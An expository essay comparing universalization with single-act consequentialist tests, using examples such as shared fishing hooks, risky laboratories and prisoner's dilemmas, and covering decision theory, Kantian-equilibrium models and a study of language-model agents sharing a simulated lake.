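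Perhaps more importantly, people often have to act on what they expect others to do. Suppose all twenty fishermen buy their hooks on the same morning, and each expects at most four others to buy one. Each then follows the rule "use the hook if you expect that at most four others will", and the fish die out. Lyons's result holds when the rule refers to what others actually do, but not when it refers to beliefs that everyone in the class could hold and that would be false if they all acted on them. The director who says that stopping would change nothing relies on such a belief.

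John's conditional rule also doesn't settle who gets the five hooks. If all twenty want one, the first five to take them benefit because the other fifteen hold back. Lyons thought that fairness explains what is wrong with this better than consequences do. Accepting this explanation means giving up the idea that the universalization test is only about results, but it may be closer to what people mean when they ask "what if everybody did that?"

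Rule consequentialists also face a dilemma, which Card (2007) describes in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*. If they add an exception whenever breaking a rule would do more good, their theory collapses into act consequentialism. If they refuse, it seems inconsistent to choose rules for their good results and then follow them when breaking them would have better results.

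Brad Hooker answers that his theory doesn't start from a commitment to produce as much good as possible. His argument for it, as Hooker and Fletcher explain, is that it fits our considered moral convictions better than other theories and gives them an impartial justification. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* concludes that this dilemma is serious but not fatal, and that we can judge the theory only by comparing it as a whole with its rivals. Anyone who thinks morality is ultimately about producing the best results will probably remain unsatisfied.

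### How many people follow the rule

So far we have imagined that everyone in the class follows the rule. Derek Parfit discusses the problem with this assumption, which he calls the *ideal world objection*, in *On What Matters* (2011). One example is the pacifist rule "never use violence". If everybody followed it, there would be no wars or murders and no need for armies, so it may well have the best results of any rule. But if a few people ignored it, they could kill or enslave everyone else.

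Making the rule conditional seems to help. "Never use violence except in self-defence" works as well as pacifism when everyone follows it and much better when some don't. But Parfit points out that if we consider only what happens when everyone follows a rule, we have no reason to prefer this exception to a terrible one. If everyone follows the rule "never use violence unless someone else has, in which case kill as many people as possible", nobody uses violence and the second half never applies. The two rules have different results only when some people don't comply. Parfit therefore proposes considering what would happen if any number of people followed the rule, not just everyone.

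According to Hooker and Fletcher, Hooker's compliance rate of 90% is a compromise. It should be close enough to 100% to preserve the idea that moral rules are for the whole of society, but low enough that we can't ignore the people who don't accept them. If one person in ten doesn't accept the code, the pacifist rule does badly and a rule permitting self-defence does much better.

Michael Ridge (2006) objected that a rule might suit a society with 90% acceptance but fail in one with less. His example is trying to convert others to good moral rules. This seems arrogant where 90% already accept them, so the best code for that society would forbid it, but it may be a duty where only 60% do. Hooker and Fletcher reply that Hooker's code already includes duties to do good for others and to prevent disasters, both limited by how much a person must sacrifice over a lifetime. They argue that these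 duties require persuading people whenever it would do enough good, whatever the acceptance rate.

The duty to prevent disasters also helps with the pacifist rule, because it can override other rules when following them would be catastrophic. But whether a disaster is likely often depends on what others are doing, so Hooker's code contains a conditional rule after all, though a broad one that people can learn.

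Ridge instead proposes calculating each code's expected value at every level of acceptance and choosing the code with the highest average. Suppose, with invented figures, that the pacifist rule scores 100 at full acceptance and 10 at every lower rate, while a rule allowing self-defence scores 95 at full acceptance and 80 at every lower rate. Averaged over every whole percentage from 1% to 100%, pacifism scores 10.9 and self-defence 80.15, so Ridge's method rules out pacifism.

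An average can still mislead. Hooker and Fletcher compare two codes at three acceptance rates:

| Acceptance rate | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 323 |
| 50% | 100 | −10 |
| 1% | 100 | −10 |
| Average | 100 | 101 |

Code B has the higher average although it is worse at every rate but one, and that rate may be unattainable. The problem shrinks if one averages over a hundred rates instead of three, because each then counts for only a hundredth of the total. In the pacifist example, perfect peace would then have to score more than 7,025 for pacifism to have the higher average. But the problem remains, because people who imagine utopias may well give them scores that high. Hooker and Fletcher suggest that Ridge could leave out unattainable rates or give less weight to remote ones. Taking this further would mean weighting each rate by its likelihood, which would make the average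 more realistic but also bring back the predictions about other people's conduct that the universalization test excluded.

They also complain that comparing just three codes in this way would take more than 300 calculations. This seems a minor problem for a computer, but the inputs would mostly be guesses. Ridge thinks we can sometimes see without calculating that one code is better at almost every rate of acceptance. He also allows codes to give separate instructions for when virtually everyone, most people or hardly anyone accepts the rules. These would be much easier to learn than a separate instruction for every percentage.

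Donald Regan avoids choosing a compliance rate. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), he imagines two people who each have a button. The result is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does, and nothing if only one does. If neither pushes, each passes the single-act test, since pushing alone would reduce the result from 6 to nothing, but together they have missed the best result. The conditional rule "push if and only if the other does" doesn't help, because two people who don't push are both following it. The unconditional rule "push" gives 10 if both follow it and nothing if only one does.

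Regan proposes that each person should be ready to cooperate, find out who else is, and then do their part in the cooperators' best plan, given how everyone else will behave. If both people with buttons are cooperators, they both push, but if one of them won't push whatever happens, the cooperator doesn't push either. In the pacifist's case, the best plan for peaceful people living among aggressors presumably includes self-defence. So Regan's approach gives sensible answers both when everyone is willing to cooperate and when only some are.

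Regan also proved that no theory concerned only with which acts people perform can guarantee the best result attainable by whichever people follow it. His own theory can, because it also requires them to look for other cooperators and respond to what they find. But each has to know who the others are and whether they can be relied on. If the people with buttons can't communicate, Regan's advice doesn't settle what they should do, and each must again estimate what the other will choose.

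### Language models on a shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, April 2024) tested universalization on AI systems. In its simulation, GovSim, several copies of a language model share a resource. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit. Five fishermen can safely take 10 tons each per month. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends. The agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then talk. In other versions, they share a pasture or pollute a river, with the same arithmetic.

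The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs, and many models exhausted it in the first month. The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink next month. On average, this made the resource last four months longer, raised each agent's total catch by 29 units and improved efficiency by 24%. These averages leave out two combinations of model and scenario that had already lasted the full 12 months, and one expensive model that the researchers didn't test.

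It is less clear that moral reasoning caused the improvement. The added sentence included the largest sustainable catch, which the agents would otherwise have had to calculate. Piatti and colleagues found that models better at this calculation also sustained the resource for longer, and that a model choosing on its own picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. So the sentence may have worked mainly by supplying that number. In a 2025 replication by Curvo and colleagues, large models could sustain the resource with or without the sentence, while smaller ones failed without it, which fits this explanation. The original study tested models from 2024 and earlier, so its failure rates are weak evidence about current systems.

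GovSim also includes a small test of partial compliance. The researchers let four GPT-4o agents settle into a pattern for three months, then added a newcomer instructed to maximize its own profit. The share of runs that lasted the full 12 months fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average total catch fell from 66 units to 34.8. In some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less, which is roughly what Regan would recommend. These runs didn't include the sentence about what would happen if everyone took too much, so they don't show whether it would have helped agents sharing a lake with one that had no interest in the others' welfare.

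## Finding where the two tests disagree

Once we settle the rule and the reference class, we can run both tests on the same numbers. Let *V*(*k*) be the total impartial value when *k* members of the class act, and let *N* be the size of the class. The single-act test compares *V*(*k* + 1) with *V*(*k*), when *k* others act, and the universalization test compares *V*(*N*) with *V*(0). The action passes each test if the first value is higher.

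As Gibbard observed, the gap between *V*(*N*) and *V*(0) is the sum of what each act adds in turn. Regan gives an example with two people, Charlotte and Emily, who could each cut across a lawn. The untouched lawn is worth 10. One crossing does 3 units of damage, two destroy the lawn, and each crossing is worth 4 in convenience. So *V* is 10 with no crossings, 11 with one and 8 with two. The first crossing adds 1 and the second subtracts 3, for a total change of −2.

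### Straight lines and curves

Suppose that each of ten laboratories gains 5 from its research and has an independent 10% chance of an accident, and that each accident has a value of −100. Each laboratory then adds an expected 5 − 10 = −5, whatever the others do, and all ten together add −50. The graph of *V* is therefore a straight line. Whenever it is, every act adds the same amount, so the total has the same sign as each act's contribution and the two tests agree.

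The two tests also agree on a curve that only rises or only falls. They can disagree when one more act would help or harm depending on how many other people act. Crossing the lawn once passes the single-act test but fails the universalization test. John's fishing hook follows the same pattern, but more people have to use it before the harm starts.

Comparing everyone with no one also misses the best result, which on the lawn is exactly one crossing. Schelling (1973) gives the example of smallpox vaccination in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. He argues that the best number of people to vaccinate was probably less than the whole population, since the vaccine carried its own risk and the last vaccinations added little protection. Someone must then decide who is exempt, just as someone had to decide who got the five hooks at the lake. Schelling suggests that people could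 take turns, draw lots, or compensate those who hold back. If the lawn recovers overnight, Charlotte and Emily could both follow a rule of taking turns, with one crossing each day, which gives 11 every day.

### Ten laboratories and one disaster

Now change one assumption about the laboratories. One or more accidents cost 100 in total, perhaps because the first pandemic would do nearly all the damage that such accidents could do. With *k* laboratories working, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9^*k*, so:

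*V*(*k*) = 5*k* − 100 × (1 − 0.9^*k*)

If *k* other laboratories are working, one more gains 5. An accident there matters only if none of the others has one, which has a probability of 0.9^*k*. The extra laboratory therefore adds an expected value of 5 − 10 × 0.9^*k*.

| Laboratories working | Chance of disaster | Total value | Added by the last to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −5.0 | −5.0 |
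| 4 | 34% | −14.4 | −2.3 |
| 7 | 52% | −17.2 | −0.3 |
| 8 | 57% | −17.0 | +0.2 |
| 10 | 65% | −15.1 | +1.1 |

The eighth laboratory passes the single-act test because the other seven together already have a 52% chance of causing the disaster. Its own 10% risk then adds only 4.8 to the expected harm, slightly less than its gain of 5. When all ten are working, the world would be 1.1 worse off if just one stopped, but 15.1 better off if they all did.

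This can happen even if all ten directors care only about impartial value. If nobody is working, nobody should start, because the first to start would subtract 5. If everybody is working, nobody should stop alone. Both situations are stable, meaning that no one person can improve on them, but one is much better than the other. This is a *coordination problem*, in which people who want exactly the same thing can end up with the worse of two stable outcomes, as Regan's two people do when they both leave their buttons alone. A conditional rule of the kind Lyons had in mind, such as "carry on only if at least seven others do", doesn't help here either, because both outcomes satisfy it.

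The expected value of carrying on therefore depends on what the directors expect of each other. If each of the other nine independently carries on with probability *q*, it is 5 − 10 × (1 − 0.1*q*)^9, which is positive only if *q* is above about 74%. The threshold is high because carrying on when everyone else has stopped loses 5, while stopping when everyone else carries on loses only 1.1.

Small agreements may not help by themselves. If five of the ten laboratories stop, the total falls from −15.1 to −16.0, because the world loses their gains and the remaining five still have a 41% chance of causing the disaster. Six have to stop before the total improves, to −14.4. But if three stop for good, that can be enough to start a chain. Each of the other seven then lowers the total by 0.3 if it continues, so an impartial director would stop too, and the case for stopping gets stronger with each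 laboratory that stops. Heal and Kunreuther prove more generally that when choices reinforce each other, and everyone is at least as well off in one stable outcome as in the others, it is possible to tip a group out of a worse one. The first three laboratories take a risk, since the total is 2.0 lower if nobody follows them.

### Can impartial people always reach the best outcome?

The single-act test never forbids anyone from doing their part in the best outcome. Clark and Pummer give a short proof in *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism*. Suppose that a group has produced the best total it can. If one member could improve the total by acting differently, the group could have done better, which contradicts the assumption. So a group of impartial people that reaches the best outcome has no reason to leave it, but the proof doesn't guarantee that they will reach it.

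In *Doing Our “Best”?*, Hayward describes an altruist named Henry who wants to campaign for political reform. An advisory organization persuades him that too few people will join in, so he would do more good by earning money and giving it to charity. His equally idealistic friends take the same advice. Together they might have won the reform, which would have done more good than all their donations, but by following the advice they made the prediction of too few supporters come true. Hayward concludes that people have two equally fundamental kinds of moral reason, one for acting as individuals and one for acting as members of a team.

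A defender of the single-act test could reply that Henry just lacks information. If he learned that his friends were willing to campaign, joining them would pass the test. This reply seems right, but only where people can talk and trust each other's answers.

All of this assumes that an outcome has a single value, whatever we compare it with. Larry Temkin rejects this. In his example, as Clark and Pummer describe it, a woman sees a child drowning in a reservoir. If she stops to take off her watch, the child will suffer brain damage, a burden of 10,000. If she dives in with it on, its battery will pollute the water and put a burden of 1 on each of the million people who drink it. Temkin argues that the second outcome is better because the burden is spread so thinly, even though the total is larger. But if 30,000 people face this choice and all dive in with their watches on, each drinker bears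 a burden of 30,000. Each rescuer has improved the outcome, but together they have made it worse, and coordination cannot make the two judgments agree.

Clark and Pummer answer that Temkin's principle has a very odd consequence. It can favour one outcome over another in which the worst-off person is better off, the second worst-off is better off, and so on up to the best-off, merely because one individual is much worse off in the second outcome. That seems a good reason to reject the principle, but anyone who keeps it can't use *V*(*k*).

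### Sixteen laboratories or seventeen

The ten-laboratory result depends on the size of the reference class. If 16 laboratories all do the research, the total is about −1.5. With 17, it is about +1.7, so the research passes the universalization test even though the chance of disaster has risen to 83%. This happens because each additional laboratory adds a gain of 5, while the loss cannot exceed 100.

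Starting work alone still has an expected value of −5 for the first of the 17 laboratories, so the action now fails the single-act test and passes the universalization test, the reverse of the earlier disagreement. It would be strange if a risk became acceptable because one more laboratory was willing to take it. Before accepting such a result, one should calculate the total for several class sizes and check whether the loss really has a ceiling. If each accident caused a further loss of 100, the total for all 17 would be −85.

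### When the disaster destroys the gains as well

So far the laboratories have kept their gains even if there was an accident. This is plausible for a moderate disaster but not for a total one. Suppose instead that an accident costs 100 and also wipes out what all the laboratories have gained. Then:

*V*(*k*) = 0.9^*k* × 5*k* − 100 × (1 − 0.9^*k*)

With *k* others working, one more laboratory now adds:

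0.9^*k* × (−5.5 − 0.5*k*)

This result depends on whether any of the other *k* laboratories has an accident. If one does, the extra laboratory makes no difference, because the damage is already done and its own gain is lost. If none does (probability 0.9^*k*), the extra laboratory has a 90% chance of gaining 5 and a 10% chance of causing a loss of 100 plus the 5*k* that the others would have gained. Its expected effect is then 4.5 − 10 − 0.5*k*, or −5.5 − 0.5*k*.

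This is negative for every *k*. The first laboratory adds −5.5, the tenth about −3.9, and all ten together −47.7. The research now fails both tests however many others are doing it, and "none act" is the only stable situation for impartial directors. The tenth laboratory can no longer justify its work by arguing that the disaster will probably happen anyway, because a disaster would make that work worthless. Its work has value only if the others avoid an accident, and in that case its own 10% risk counts in full.

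In the ten-laboratory example, the tenth laboratory's contribution would be slightly negative even if an accident would destroy only a quarter of everyone's gains.

So an agent has less excuse for joining in when the possible catastrophe would kill everyone than when the disaster would be limited. This could reverse if people enjoyed the gains for years before the catastrophe, or if the extra participant made the others safer. The tests can also disagree when a disaster would destroy the gains. If the direct loss were 30 instead of 100, the first three laboratories would each add value, the fourth would add nothing and every later one would reduce the total, much as on the lawn. But each further laboratory would still look worse than the one before, because it would put more of other people's gains at risk.

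### When someone else would act instead

Even when each laboratory adds the same expected harm, the tests can disagree if stopping leads someone else to start, as with the director whose funder would move the work elsewhere. In the version where every accident counts as −100 and each laboratory adds −5, the director adds nothing by carrying on, because a replacement would add the same −5. The universalization test still gives −50 for ten laboratories, provided that the replacement is one of the ten and would stop with the others.

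If an identical laboratory is likely but not certain to take over, carrying on still has a negative expected value. With a probability *r* of replacement, carrying on adds (1 − *r*) × (−5). Even at 90% that is −0.5, so the act still fails on impartial value. Carrying on is better than stopping only if the replacement would be worse than the current laboratory.

### When agents count only their own gains

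In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each person does better by acting, whatever the others do, but everyone does better if nobody acts than if everyone does. *No-harm principle, rationality, and Pareto optimality in games* (Hargreaves Heap and Ismail, 2022) uses a standard two-person version. Each person gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both act. If only one acts, that person gets 4 and the other gets 1.

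The total falls in a straight line, from 6 when nobody acts to 5 when one person does and 4 when both do. Each act gives 1 to the person who acts and takes 2 from the other, so both tests favor holding back if they count everyone's value equally. The tests disagree only when each person counts just their own value. Each then gains 1 by acting, but if both act, each gets 2 instead of 3.

Regan proves that people who all care only about impartial value can't face a prisoner's dilemma. If acting is the impartially best choice for each person whatever the others do, then switching people from not acting to acting, one at a time, never lowers the total. The total when everyone acts therefore can't be lower than when nobody does. The ten impartial directors can get stuck only because whether carrying on is best for each of them depends on how many others are working.

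A small change turns their situation into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each laboratory keeps its own gains, all ten share the losses from a disaster equally, and each director cares only about her own laboratory. Carrying on earns a laboratory 5 and raises its own expected loss by at most 1, so each director does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. But if all ten carry on, each expects a net loss of 1.5, while none would lose anything if they all stopped.

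Schelling asks how many people must hold back together before they are better off than if everyone had acted. In this version, nine of the ten directors must stop. Each of the nine then loses 1, rather than the 1.5 they would each lose if all ten acted, while the tenth gains 4. Any of the nine could do better by starting again. Impartial directors only need to reach the better outcome once, since none would then want to leave it, but self-interested directors need an enforceable agreement or some other way to make each one's choice depend on the others'.

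The laboratories don't face a prisoner's dilemma if most of the harm falls on outsiders. If each bears only 1% of the harm from a disaster, each expects a net gain of about 4.3 when all ten continue, so they have no private reason to agree to stop. The research passes both tests when only the laboratories' own gains and losses are counted. It fails the universalization test only when everyone else is counted too.

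These situations can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Schelling describes professional hockey players who thought it foolish not to wear a helmet but didn't wear one because the others didn't. Some feared ridicule, which would disappear if everyone wore a helmet, so that part of the problem was coordination. Others believed helmets would make them play worse, so they would have wanted to take theirs off even if everyone else kept theirs on, and only a league rule could have solved that.

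Hargreaves Heap and Ismail suggest a moral constraint instead of a penalty. In their model, two players take turns to accept the current outcome or move to another. Neither may settle on an outcome that leaves the other worse off than at an agreed starting point. If they start with both acting, one can safely hold back, because the other isn't allowed to stop there and take the 4. Because both players look ahead, they both end up holding back. But the result depends heavily on the starting point. If they start where one player gets 4 and the other gets 1, the model can also support that outcome. Among the laboratories, the constraint would protect the public only if the directors counted outsiders among the people they must not harm.

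The following checks help to find out why the tests disagree in a particular case. More than one may apply.

| What to check | Source of the disagreement | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting everyone, would one more act help at some numbers and harm at others? | *V* is curved | Sharing out the best number of acts, or getting enough people to switch together |
| If this agent stopped, would someone else act instead? | The baseline already includes the harm | Checking how certain the replacement is, and getting it to stop too |
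| Does the act pass only when the agent ignores other people's losses? | Private value differs from impartial value | An enforceable rule, or making those who act pay for the harm |
| Does adding a few members to the class reverse the universalization test? | The total is close to zero, or the loss has a ceiling | Testing several class sizes, and asking whether the disaster would destroy the gains too |

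## Weighing how far others' choices follow one's own

The calculations so far have mostly treated other people's choices as fixed. But if one laboratory stops, the others may become more likely to stop too. Choices that tend to match are *linked choices*, and they might match for two different reasons. One choice may influence the other, as when a laboratory copies its neighbour's safety rules. Or two people may choose alike without contact because they reason alike, as when two students who learned the same faulty method make the same mistake in an exam.

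The single-act test already counts influence among an act's consequences, but philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether it should count similarity as well.

### Influence

People influence each other by retaliating, setting precedents and being imitated. The effect of retaliation is the easiest to calculate. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, two people might each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each person gets more by defecting, whatever the other does.

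Now suppose they play repeatedly and one always copies the other's last move. If the other player defects once and then goes back to cooperating, he gains 2 in the first round and loses 3 in the next. This is worth doing only if the chance of a next round is below two-thirds. Above that, even a completely selfish player should cooperate.

Imitation can reach people whom the agent never meets. Makrehchi (2025), in *When Small Acts Scale*, models how it spreads. An act directly affects *b* people. Each of them takes it up and passes it on to *b* more with probability *q*. The effect on each person shrinks by a factor *α* with every further step, and the spread ends after *d* steps. If the effect on each person directly reached is *w*, then:

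total effect = *w* × *b* × (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*^(*d* − 1)), where *r* = *b* × *α* × *q*

Imitation multiplies the direct effect by the sum in brackets. If *r* is below 1, the sum never exceeds 1/(1 − *r*). If *r* is 1, it equals the number of steps, and if *r* is above 1, it grows faster with every step.

In one of Makrehchi's examples, whose inputs are all assumed, someone publicly endorses vaccination to five friends. With *α* at 0.6, *q* at 0.7 and six steps, *r* is 2.1 and the multiplier is about 77. If booking an appointment is a nuisance and people care less, so that *α* falls to 0.3 and *q* to 0.4, then *r* is 0.6 and the multiplier is at most 2.5.

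Makrehchi concludes that when *r* is above 1, "what if everyone did this?" is more than a thought experiment, because acting publicly on a rule is likely to start it spreading. That seems right in principle, but when the harm depends on how many people act, as it does with the fishing hooks, *b* × *q* is a better guide than *r* to whether one act could grow into a general practice. The factor *α* in *r* reduces the effect on each person, not the number of people reached. In the second vaccination example, *b* × *q* is 2, so the number of people reached doubles at each step and comes to 315 after six steps, even though *r* is only 0.6.

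The value of *q* also needs care. Another of Makrehchi's examples is wearing a mask early in a pandemic, with eight contacts, *α* at 0.7, *q* at 0.6 and five steps, which gives a multiplier of about 181. But if 60% of people would have worn masks anyway, and seeing one more mask raises this to 65%, only the extra 5 percentage points count. With *q* at 0.05, *r* falls to 0.28 and the multiplier to about 1.4.

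Even where *r* is high, the growth has to stop. Makrehchi acknowledges that the model overcounts when people's contacts overlap, and a laboratory in a field of 14 has only 13 others to influence. Influence can also work in the opposite direction. Makrehchi cites research in which each bystander became less likely to help as the number of onlookers grew, and a laboratory that closes may free up money and staff for its competitors. The model can't represent either effect, because *q* is never negative.

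### How much influence is enough

Even weak influence on others can change which choice has the higher expected value. In the case of the ten laboratories and one disaster, one laboratory stopping alone left the world worse off by 1.1, while all ten stopping left it better off by 15.1. Suppose the other nine will carry on if one director does, but might all stop if she stops. The table shows how likely that must be before stopping has the higher expected value.

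| What the director counts | All nine follow, or none do | Each of the nine follows independently |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's gains and losses | 7% | 45% |
| Her own laboratory's gains and its tenth of the losses | 75% | 82% |

An impartial director should therefore stop if there is even a 7% chance that the others will all follow her. They probably won't, but she doesn't need to expect it, because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. The required probability is much higher if the others decide independently, because then only a few may follow, and that, like a small agreement, can make things worse.

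A self-interested director needs much more confidence, because stopping alone costs her laboratory 4.6.

### Similar reasoning without influence

Now suppose that the two people in the prisoner's dilemma play only once, in separate rooms, and that neither will ever learn what the other did, so neither can influence the other's choice. But they have the same background and think in much the same way, so each thinks there is a probability *m* that the other will make the same choice.

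In *evidential decision theory*, which Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), one calculates an act's expected value from the probabilities one would assign on learning that one had done it. Cooperating is evidence that the other person cooperates too. So:

expected payoff of cooperating = 3*m*

expected payoff of defecting = *m* + 5 × (1 − *m*) = 5 − 4*m*

Cooperating is better when 3*m* is greater than 5 − 4*m*, so *m* must exceed 5/7 (about 71%). If the choices match 90% of the time, a cooperator can expect 2.7 and a defector 1.4.

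In *causal decision theory*, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper defended in 1978, one counts only what an act would cause. The other person's choice doesn't depend on one's own, so its probability stays the same whichever option one considers. Defecting gives 5 instead of 3 if the other person cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if they defect, so it is better for any value of *m*, even 100%.

A causal theorist would say that the evidential calculation confuses getting good news with producing good results. In the standard hypothetical example, a gene causes both lung cancer and a desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. Taking up smoking would be bad news, because it suggests that one has the gene, but abstaining would do nothing to prevent cancer, so it seems foolish to give up the pleasure of smoking just to avoid the evidence.

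Evidential theorists can reply that the smoking case differs from the prisoner's dilemma. Someone who feels the desire to smoke already has the bad news, and learns nothing further from lighting a cigarette. In the prisoner's dilemma, the evidence comes from the reasoning itself, which isn't finished until the person decides. They can also point out that when players' choices match 90% of the time, cooperators do almost twice as well as defectors, and argue that it is odd to call a way of deciding rational if it predictably leaves people poorer.

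David Lewis answered a version of this argument, about a related puzzle, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He held that when a situation rewards irrationality, ending up richer doesn't show that someone chose well. In the prisoner's dilemma, every cooperator could have gotten more by defecting, given what the other person did. The two sides can't settle the matter by calculating, because one compares people who cooperate with people who defect, while the other compares what a single person would get from each option.

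Even if the evidential theorist is right, a high rate of matching doesn't prove that choices are linked. If 90% of people defect, two strangers who choose independently will match 82% of the time, well above 5/7. But a person who cooperates still has only a 10% chance of meeting another cooperator, so cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.3 and defecting 1.4. The case for cooperating depends on how much one's own choice changes the probability of the other's, given everything one already knows about both people. For most pairs of strangers, that change is probably small.

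### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares offer another view in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They treat a decision as the output of a procedure, like the answer a calculator gives. Two calculators of the same make will give the same answer to the same sum, although neither influences the other. On this view, someone who knows that another person is following the same procedure should choose the output that would have the best results if it were produced everywhere the procedure runs. Two copies of one computer program in a prisoner's dilemma would therefore both cooperate. But Yudkowsky and Soares agree with causal theorists about the gene, because it doesn't run the smoker's decision procedure, so a different decision would leave it unchanged.

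This is close to universalization, but the reference class includes only people whose reasoning actually matches one's own, regardless of whom a moral theory counts as being in a similar position. Among the 14 laboratories, that might be all of them, two or none. It is also unclear what it takes for two people to follow the same procedure. Copies of a program do so by construction, but directors with different training and worries probably share only some steps.

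Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had argued that sufficiently rational people should cooperate for this sort of reason, tested the idea in 1983. He asked twenty friends to choose once, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, knowing that their choice would count against each of the other nineteen. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15, while all twenty would have earned $57 if everyone had cooperated. The friends were thoughtful people, and Hofstadter had explained the same problem to them in the same words, so similar circumstances and similar intelligence are evidently not enough to make people choose alike.

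### Giving some weight to "what if we both did this?"

Economists have modeled people who universalize without believing that others will follow them. In John Roemer's *Kantian equilibrium* (2010), nobody would prefer that everyone changed what they do in the same way, whereas in an ordinary equilibrium nobody would gain by changing alone.

Suppose two people fish the same lake, and each catches 12 fish a day, minus one for every day in their combined weekly total. If each asks only what is best given the other's choice, both fish four days a week and catch 16 fish each. Each would then prefer that they both fished 25% less. At three days, they catch 18 each, and neither would want both of them to fish more or less. People who start from different amounts can still ask whether they would want everyone to change by the same percentage. But keeping to three days depends on both people asking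 this, because if one fishes three days, the other could catch about 20 fish by fishing four and a half.

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo moralis*, allow for people who are only partly Kantian. Their agent has a *degree of morality*, *k*, which here is a number between 0 and 1 and not the number of people acting. The agent maximizes:

(1 − *k*) × payoff given what the other is expected to do + *k* × payoff if the other did the same

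With *k* at 0, this is ordinary self-interest, and with *k* at 1, the agent does whatever would be best if everyone did it. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the agent expects the other person to defect, cooperating is worth 3*k* and defecting is worth 1, so she cooperates if *k* is above 1/3. If she expects the other person to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5 − 4*k*, so she cooperates if *k* is above 1/2.

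If she thinks the other person is equally likely to cooperate or not, she cooperates when *k* exceeds 3/7. This is equivalent to the evidential result, because someone who believes the other person will copy her with probability 3/7, and otherwise choose at random, expects their choices to match 5/7 of the time. The arithmetic is the same, but *m* is a belief about the other person, while *k* is the weight the agent gives to an imagined case.

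Because the sums are identical, behaviour alone may not reveal which of them explains it. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) lists three ways to interpret this kind of reasoning. People may simply be considering what would happen if others did the same, they may believe that others are like them and will choose alike, or they may believe, sometimes quite irrationally, that their own choice makes others more likely to do the same. *k* is a moral concern only on the first interpretation, since the other two are beliefs about linked choices and could be false.

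*Universalization and the Origins of Fiscal Capacity* (Muñoz-Sobrado, 2025) models tax evasion without these beliefs. Each citizen is too small a part of the population to affect public spending, and knows it. If the government spends all its revenue on public goods, and each unit of tax buys goods worth 2, a citizen with *k* at 0.1 hides 20% less income than a selfish one. If the government diverts the money to a ruling elite, universal honesty achieves less, so the same citizen hides more.

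*Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) explains that, with many people, *k* is the probability with which the agent imagines each of the others independently switching to her own choice. The last figure in the table above, about 0.82, can therefore be read as a probability. A director who cares only about her own laboratory and expects the other nine to carry on would need to imagine each of them independently stopping with at least that probability before she would stop.

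Alger and Weibull argue that evolution can favour such a concern, even if it costs people money, when people tend to meet others of their own type. If cooperators mostly meet cooperators, someone who does what would be best if both did it will often meet someone who does the same. Alger and Weibull show that the stable value of *k* depends on how strong this tendency is. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) notes in a survey of such models that the stable value is zero when people meet at random. So a real link between people's choices in the past could explain why people now universalize where there is no link, but it would not justify the habit.

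### How much weight people actually give it

Measuring *k* requires separating it from beliefs about others and from ordinary concern for them. In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (2023), Van Leeuwen and Alger had 136 people at Tilburg University each make choices in 18 two-person games. One player moved first, and participants chose for both roles because they had an equal chance of either. They also stated what they thought others would do, and could earn money for accurate guesses.

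In one of the games, for example, the first player can refuse to invest, which gives both players 30 points. If she invests, the second player can either share the proceeds equally or keep 90 and leave her 10. An equal share is 50 points each in one version of the game and 70 in another. A first player who is sure that the second will keep 90 should ignore this difference if she cares only about what will really happen. But if she would share equally as the second player, and gives weight to what would happen if both players behaved like her, she is more likely to invest when the equal share is 70.

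The researchers estimated each person's *k* together with their dislike of being worse off or better off than the other player. After they excluded 24 people with implausibly large estimates, the remaining 112 had a median *k* of 0.10 and a mean of 0.13, with a range from −0.16 to 0.72. Fitting a single *k* to everyone also gave 0.10, or 0.20 assuming a standard form of risk aversion. The model with risk aversion fitted the choices better, so the higher estimate deserves at least as much attention.

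Both figures are well below the 1/3 and 1/2 needed in the prisoner's dilemma above. The participants' dislike of inequality could also make them cooperate, but including it at the typical estimated strength doesn't change the result. If the other person cooperates, defecting scores 3.4 and cooperating 3.0. If the other person defects, defecting scores 1.0 and cooperating −0.5. So the typical participant should defect either way, though a few people at the upper end of the range would cooperate.

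The weight people give to universalizing may also depend on whether they are reminded to do it. In *Does a veil of ignorance trigger the inner Kantian in us?*, Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2024) let participants gain money at another person's expense, as if selling a defective product. Some chose after learning that they were the seller. Others chose while they still had an equal chance of being the buyer, and they were less likely to sell. Describing the choice as a market sale made people more selfish by reducing their concern for the other person, but the estimated *k* stayed roughly the same.

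These results involve small stakes and anonymous individuals, so they are weak evidence of what a company's directors would do. But they suggest that asking "what if everybody did that?" has some effect on most people, though usually too little to outweigh a large private gain.

### When universalization is a prediction

The universalization test predicts what will happen only if nearly everyone in the reference class acts as the agent does, either because of the agent's choice or because the same reasoning produces all their choices. This is plausible for copies of a program, for a few organizations that watch each other closely, or for someone whose public example others follow. In these cases, the expected value of the single act should take the others' predicted choices into account, and the two tests will usually agree. A causal decision theorist will count those choices only if the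 agent's choice influences them.

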